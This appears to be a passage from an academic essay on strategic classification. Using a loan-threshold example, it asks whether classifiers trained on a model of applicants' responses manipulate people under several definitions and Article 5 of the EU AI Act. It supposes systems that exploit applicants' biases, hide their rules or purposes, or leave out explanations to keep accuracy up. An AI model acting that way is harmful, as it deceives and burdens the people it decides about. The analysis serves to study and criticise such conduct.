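
One objection is that the applicant does not know why the threshold is 2. They may think it marks the score of a typical good borrower, when a score of 0 is enough and the rest is an allowance for gaming. Someone with a score of 1 might wrongly conclude that they cannot afford a loan. Defenders can reply that students do not know how examiners set pass marks either, and that a roughly correct idea is enough. The bank could also fix the problem by publishing its reason along with its threshold. In the standard response model the bank loses nothing by doing this, because the applicant's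 best response depends only on the threshold and the cost of moving.

However, people may not understand a rule even when it is published. Most participants in the college study by Ebrahimi and colleagues planned badly when the published weights were unequal.

The argument's next premise is that people choose knowingly whether to respond. In the standard model, an applicant can always choose not to respond, and never spends more on responding than the decision is worth to them. But someone who needs a loan to keep their home cannot easily refuse. By Susser and colleagues' definitions, an incentive that nobody could reasonably resist is coercion, and calling it that does little to defend the bank.

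Grant makes a broader objection in the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*. She says that offering a choice is "not sufficient", since mice in a maze also choose between left and right. Her example is paying poor people to take part in research. Nobody worries much about coercion if the research is a questionnaire, but if it involves painful procedures, she says we should first ask whether the researcher should be doing the study at all. Likewise, a lender should first ask whether it should reward the behaviour its classifier encourages.

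Defenders can correctly reply that the classifier did not create the applicants' lack of alternatives, and that a bank that ignored responses would have the same power over them. But a bank that trains on responses makes more use of that power. If applicants had an alternative worth 1.5, the most accurate threshold would be only 0.5, and the average burden on a creditworthy applicant would be 0.025, compared with 0.4 when they have no alternative. A bank that trains for accuracy therefore requires the most effort from applicants who have no alternative.

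The remaining premise is that prices and exams influence people in the same way. Critics answer that a good teacher designs an exam so that students learn, while the usual training objective doesn't account for whether applicants end up better off. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an extreme example in which everyone scores just below or just above 0, and only those above 0 deserve acceptance. A threshold of 2 classifies everyone correctly, but the deserving applicants spend almost as much to reach it as acceptance is worth to them, such as nearly $10,000 for a loan worth $10,000.

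Gradient descent also reinforces any change in behaviour that lowers the loss, whether people improve, game the rule or give up. In Penn and Patty's example, the most accurate rule nearly eliminated the compliance it was supposed to detect. A person would probably reject that rule, but gradient descent includes no human review.

Ordinary pricing is a weak analogy for a classifier trained on accuracy alone. Defenders might use it to argue that shopkeepers do not aim at their customers' welfare either, yet few people call their pricing manipulation. But a shop earns money only from customers who think the product is worth its price, so their interests affect its profits. A bank that trains for accuracy gains as much from a correct refusal as from a good loan, and applicants' effort does not count.

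A designer can make the analogy stronger by adding a welfare penalty to the objective. Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that the system has the "responsibility" to choose carefully among equally accurate models, because they can affect people very differently. Influence can also be the purpose of a system. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The software would be useless if it did not change what students believe, and students can consent to that change.

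### Ignoring responses is not neutral

If the bank responded to these objections by training without a response model, it would still influence applicants. Their total effort is the same at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, so the bank's choice only affects who makes that effort.

Harm is difficult to measure because it depends on what we compare the result with. The threshold of 2 leaves creditworthy applicants worse off than a threshold of 0 would, but better off than a threshold of 3. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for recommender systems, where the comparison could be with a random order, a competitor's system or no platform.

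A critic can still object to how the bank uses people's effort. At a threshold of 0, the effort is an unwanted side effect that costs the bank money, whereas at 2 the bank uses it to tell creditworthy applicants from bad risks. This difference matters if institutions should be judged by what they use people for as well as by the consequences of their rules.

### A published rule and a rational response model

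Suppose the bank trains with a response model in which applicants judge costs and benefits correctly, then publishes its threshold of 2. The incentive and intent that Carroll and colleagues describe are present, since the bank lowers its loss in training by planning for what applicants will do. But Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because the influence is not covert. Article 5 should not apply either, because the published threshold doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

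Grant's test is harder to pass. Telling good risks from bad ones is a defensible purpose, and the response is voluntary if applicants have other options, but the rule is weakest on its effect on character. At a threshold of 2, everyone who raises their score does so by gaming, and a creditworthy person with a score of 1 who refuses to game gets no loan. The rule therefore rewards honest borrowers for misrepresenting themselves. This objection would not apply if people could raise their scores only by real improvement, such as paying off debts.

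### The same rule kept secret

If the bank trains in the same way but hides its threshold, it defeats the purpose of its training, because the threshold of 2 works only if creditworthy applicants know they have to reach it. If nobody moves, the bank rejects everyone between 0 and 2, and 20% of its decisions are wrong.

Guessing the threshold does not help. If applicants respond to last year's threshold of 1, those who start between −1 and 1 move up to 1, and those between 1 and 2 stay where they are because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects both groups, so its error is still 20%, and a fifth of applicants have wasted an average effort of 1.

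Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study this kind of guessing over many rounds. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the institution can change its classifier after each decision. Since applicants cannot see the current classifier, they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Each classifier's weight is γ times the weight of the one that came after it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives older classifiers more influence on the average.

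Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the largest number of mistakes an institution might make by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. People with long memories keep responding to rules that the institution has already dropped.

In other cases, keeping the rule secret multiplies the mistakes by roughly k, the largest number of different original feature sets that people could change into the same one. When the rule is public, people who cannot win acceptance don't change their features, so the institution sees a rejected person's original features and can learn from them. When the rule is secret, people have to guess, so a rejected person may have changed their features, and the institution cannot tell which of up to k original sets they had. Shao and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits the total increase to roughly k/(1 − γ).

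These are worst-case results for institutions that do not randomise, and they assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. They show that secrecy can backfire, but not that it usually does. In the Nairobi experiment, the ordinary rules did work better when they were secret, though participants had only a week to work each one out.

Keeping a formula confidential is not necessarily manipulation. Applicants may know that the bank scores them and have a fair idea of what it values. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it becomes manipulation if the bank tries to get applicants to act on false beliefs, for example by leaving last year's threshold on its website. They similarly call it manipulative for Uber to mislead drivers with maps that mix current and predicted demand. But they do not think it is clearly manipulative for Uber to line up a driver's next ride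 before the current one ends, because drivers probably understand what is happening.

Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree. People may not know the rule, how the institution trained it, or even that a system is making the decision. It is unclear which kind of ignorance matters most. Surveys may not settle the question, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

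Grant's test is stricter about secrecy than Article 5. A secret rule is hard to justify under her standard of voluntariness because applicants cannot give informed agreement to terms they do not know. Under Article 5, confidentiality alone is probably not a manipulative technique, and a regulator would also have to show distorted decisions and significant harm.

### A response model that includes people's biases

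Now suppose the threshold is public but the response model includes psychological biases, as in the prospect-theory model of Lv and colleagues. Applicants can benefit when the bank knows about a bias. If fear of wasted effort stops everyone from moving more than 1, the bank can lower its threshold from 2 to 1 and still make no errors, and the average burden on creditworthy people falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

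The same knowledge can also harm applicants. Suppose they think of the loan as already theirs, and dread losing it so much that they are willing to move up to 2.5 for something worth 2. The best threshold is then 2.5, which again produces no errors. But creditworthy applicants who start between 0 and 0.5 now spend more than the loan is worth, on average $11,250 for a benefit of $10,000. The bank's last 5 percentage points of accuracy depend on this mistake, because without the bias these applicants would stay where they are and the bank would wrongly refuse them.

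If the bank accepts people at random, it could also profit from their misjudgment of the odds. In the model of Lv and colleagues, people treat a 10% chance as if it were 17%. Leaving the other biases aside, they would spend up to 0.34 on a chance of acceptance that is worth only 0.2. If the bank's objective included income from application fees, training could lead it to sell many such chances.

Susser and colleagues would probably not call the published threshold of 2.5 manipulative. Their closest example is a message Uber sends to drivers who try to log off, telling them they are, say, $10 short of earning $330. The message exploits people's preoccupation with goals, but Susser and colleagues judge it neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if such messages arrived just as a driver's bills were due and the driver did not know why. A bank would be doing something similar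 if it secretly set each applicant's threshold according to how much that person dreaded a loss.

Some philosophers believe that manipulation can be open. Susser and colleagues discuss Moti Gorin's example of an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink, to beat that colleague to a promotion. They reply that the colleague is either coerced or moved by bad reasons. This reply is less convincing for the threshold of 2.5. Applicants can see the threshold, but they would reasonably assume that the bank set it to identify good borrowers, not that the bank was also counting on some applicants to overspend. So by the standard of the cigarette warning, part of the influence may be hidden.

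Grant objects that incentives are based on a psychology that treats people as "reactive and malleable", like the mouse, rather than as fully autonomous rational agents. A classifier that relies on people's mistakes fits this description well.

The law offers limited protection here. Point (b) would generally not apply, because fear of losing something is a common human tendency rather than a vulnerability due to age, disability or circumstances. It might apply if the lender had learned that people in serious debt overspend out of desperation. Point (a) requires the system to impair people's ability to decide, and the lender could argue that people had this bias before its classifier existed.

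### A system that also sets the costs

An institution may control what it costs people to change their features as well as the rule itself. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that counts an applicant's credit cards and also issues cards. By changing its fees, interest rates or eligibility criteria, it can make another card easier or harder to get. The training objective then becomes

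minimise over c and f: Σᵢ ℓ( f(Δ_c(xᵢ; f)), yᵢ ) + r(c₀, c),

where c₀ is the original cost function, c is the new one, and r is a penalty for the change.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this on artificial data with two features. The first averages −0.5 for people with negative labels and 0.5 for people with positive ones, and it varies so little within each class that it identifies almost everyone correctly if nobody changes their features. The second feature is noise. Changing their features reduces people's utility by 0.5 for each unit by which the sum of the two rises, and by almost nothing if the sum stays the same or falls. They can therefore raise the informative feature with almost no loss by lowering the other one by the same amount.

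| Cost function | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|
| The original one | About 72% |
| One learned together with the classifier | 97% |
| The best one available | 100% |

With the original costs, the classifier has to rely on the sum of the features, including the noise. The learner that could change the costs raised the cost of increasing the first feature from 0.5 to 2.3 per unit, and the cost of increasing the second from 0.5 to 0.6. To raise the first feature by 1 at almost no cost, people now had to lower the second by nearly 4. The experiment shows how much accuracy a learner can gain by controlling costs in a favourable case, but it did not measure how the new costs affected people's welfare.

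The loan example shows that the effect on applicants can be good or bad. Suppose half of the bank's applicants will move at most 1 and half at most 3, so its lowest possible error is 10%. If the bank doubles everyone's costs, these limits fall to 0.5 and 1.5, and the lowest possible error falls to 5%. Creditworthy people also benefit, as long as all movement is gaming. If the bank sets its threshold at the midpoint of the two limits both times, the threshold falls from 2 to 1, and their average burden falls by half.

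If higher scores make people creditworthy, however, doubling the costs leaves fewer applicants creditworthy. When everyone will raise their score by up to 2 and the threshold is 0, 70% of applicants end up creditworthy, but only 60% do after the costs double. The bank's accuracy would not reveal this loss, because the bank makes no errors in either case.

Susser and colleagues would ask whether people understand why the costs have changed. Customers usually assume that a card fee covers the bank's expenses or adds to its profit. If the bank raised the fee to make its credit scores harder to game and let customers keep believing this, the case would resemble the bribed health warning. If it announced the reason, the fee would be an open incentive, or coercion if it left people with no acceptable alternative.

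Grant's standard of voluntariness is also harder to meet, because the same institution now decides what applicants must show and what doing so costs them. Article 5 would rarely apply to an openly announced fee, even one that caused hardship, unless the system also exploited people's poverty or impaired their ability to decide.

### Where the tests agree and where they split

| Version | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | Grant | Article 5 |
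|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule, rational response model | Not manipulation | Not covert | Acceptable if people have alternatives and the rule doesn't reward dishonesty | Not prohibited |
| Secret rule | Manipulation if the institution means to mislead | More covert | Weak on voluntariness | Probably not prohibited |
| Response model with biases | Probably not, if open and the same for everyone | Harm present, covertness doubtful | Fails | Depends on the kind of vulnerability |
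| System also sets costs | Manipulation if it conceals its purpose | Depends on disclosure and harm | Depends on purpose and alternatives | Rarely prohibited |

The tests differ least on the public rule with a rational response model. None of them classifies it as manipulation, though Grant might still object to it. A lender that secretly tailored its rule to each person's financial desperation and caused serious harm would probably fail all of them.

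The tests differ most clearly on the model that includes people's biases. For Susser and colleagues, and largely for Carroll and colleagues, the problem is what people do not know, so fuller disclosure can turn manipulation into persuasion. Grant would still object if the bank depended on people's mistakes after disclosure. The law usually applies later than the other tests because it requires significant harm.

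### Whether a learner without intent can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. Under this definition, a training process such as gradient descent cannot manipulate people by itself, because it has no intentions. But Susser and colleagues also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. We can therefore judge the institution that set up the training by what it should have expected.

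Carroll and colleagues do not require a system to have a mind, and they describe several tests for intent. In one, by their co-author Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. SERM meets all four conditions when it gets creditworthy applicants to move up to 2. Other thresholds were available, the training code computes the features people will present, the response model predicts the movement, and the movement lowers the loss.

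Steering without a response model may fail the foresight condition. In the earlier bank example, head office copies thresholds from its most accurate branches to its least accurate ones. The thresholds drift towards 2 although nothing in the process predicts how applicants will behave. Applicants end up in the same position as under SERM, so a definition that requires foresight would exclude the bank's process but not SERM, even though the result is the same.

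Carroll and colleagues point out that if manipulation required no intent, it would include a system that tries actions at random and once influences someone covertly and harmfully by accident, which seems wrong. They also mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's less demanding standard, which requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. This standard fits the head office well if it wants fewer errors and does not care how its branches achieve them.

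Intending to move people is also different from intending to hide the influence. Under a rational response model, concealing why the bank chose its threshold does nothing to improve SERM's results. With biased applicants, it may help a good deal. If the bank explained that people who started between 0 and 0.5 would lose by moving up to 2.5, some of them would stop doing so, and the bank's error would rise. A system that also chose what to tell applicants would therefore have an incentive to leave out that explanation.

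Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers distortion that is a system's objective or effect, but it also uses the word "purposefully". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest interpreting "purposefully" through incentive, intent and covertness, and defining intent without requiring human-like reasoning. This would separate systematic manipulation from random accidents.

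*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intent to a system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability would often be the easiest to prove against an institution that trains through a response model, because the model is a written prediction of what the classifier will lead people to do. If institutions were liable only for effects they had actually predicted, they could protect themselves by not building such a model. A negligence standard avoids this by also covering effects they should have foreseen.
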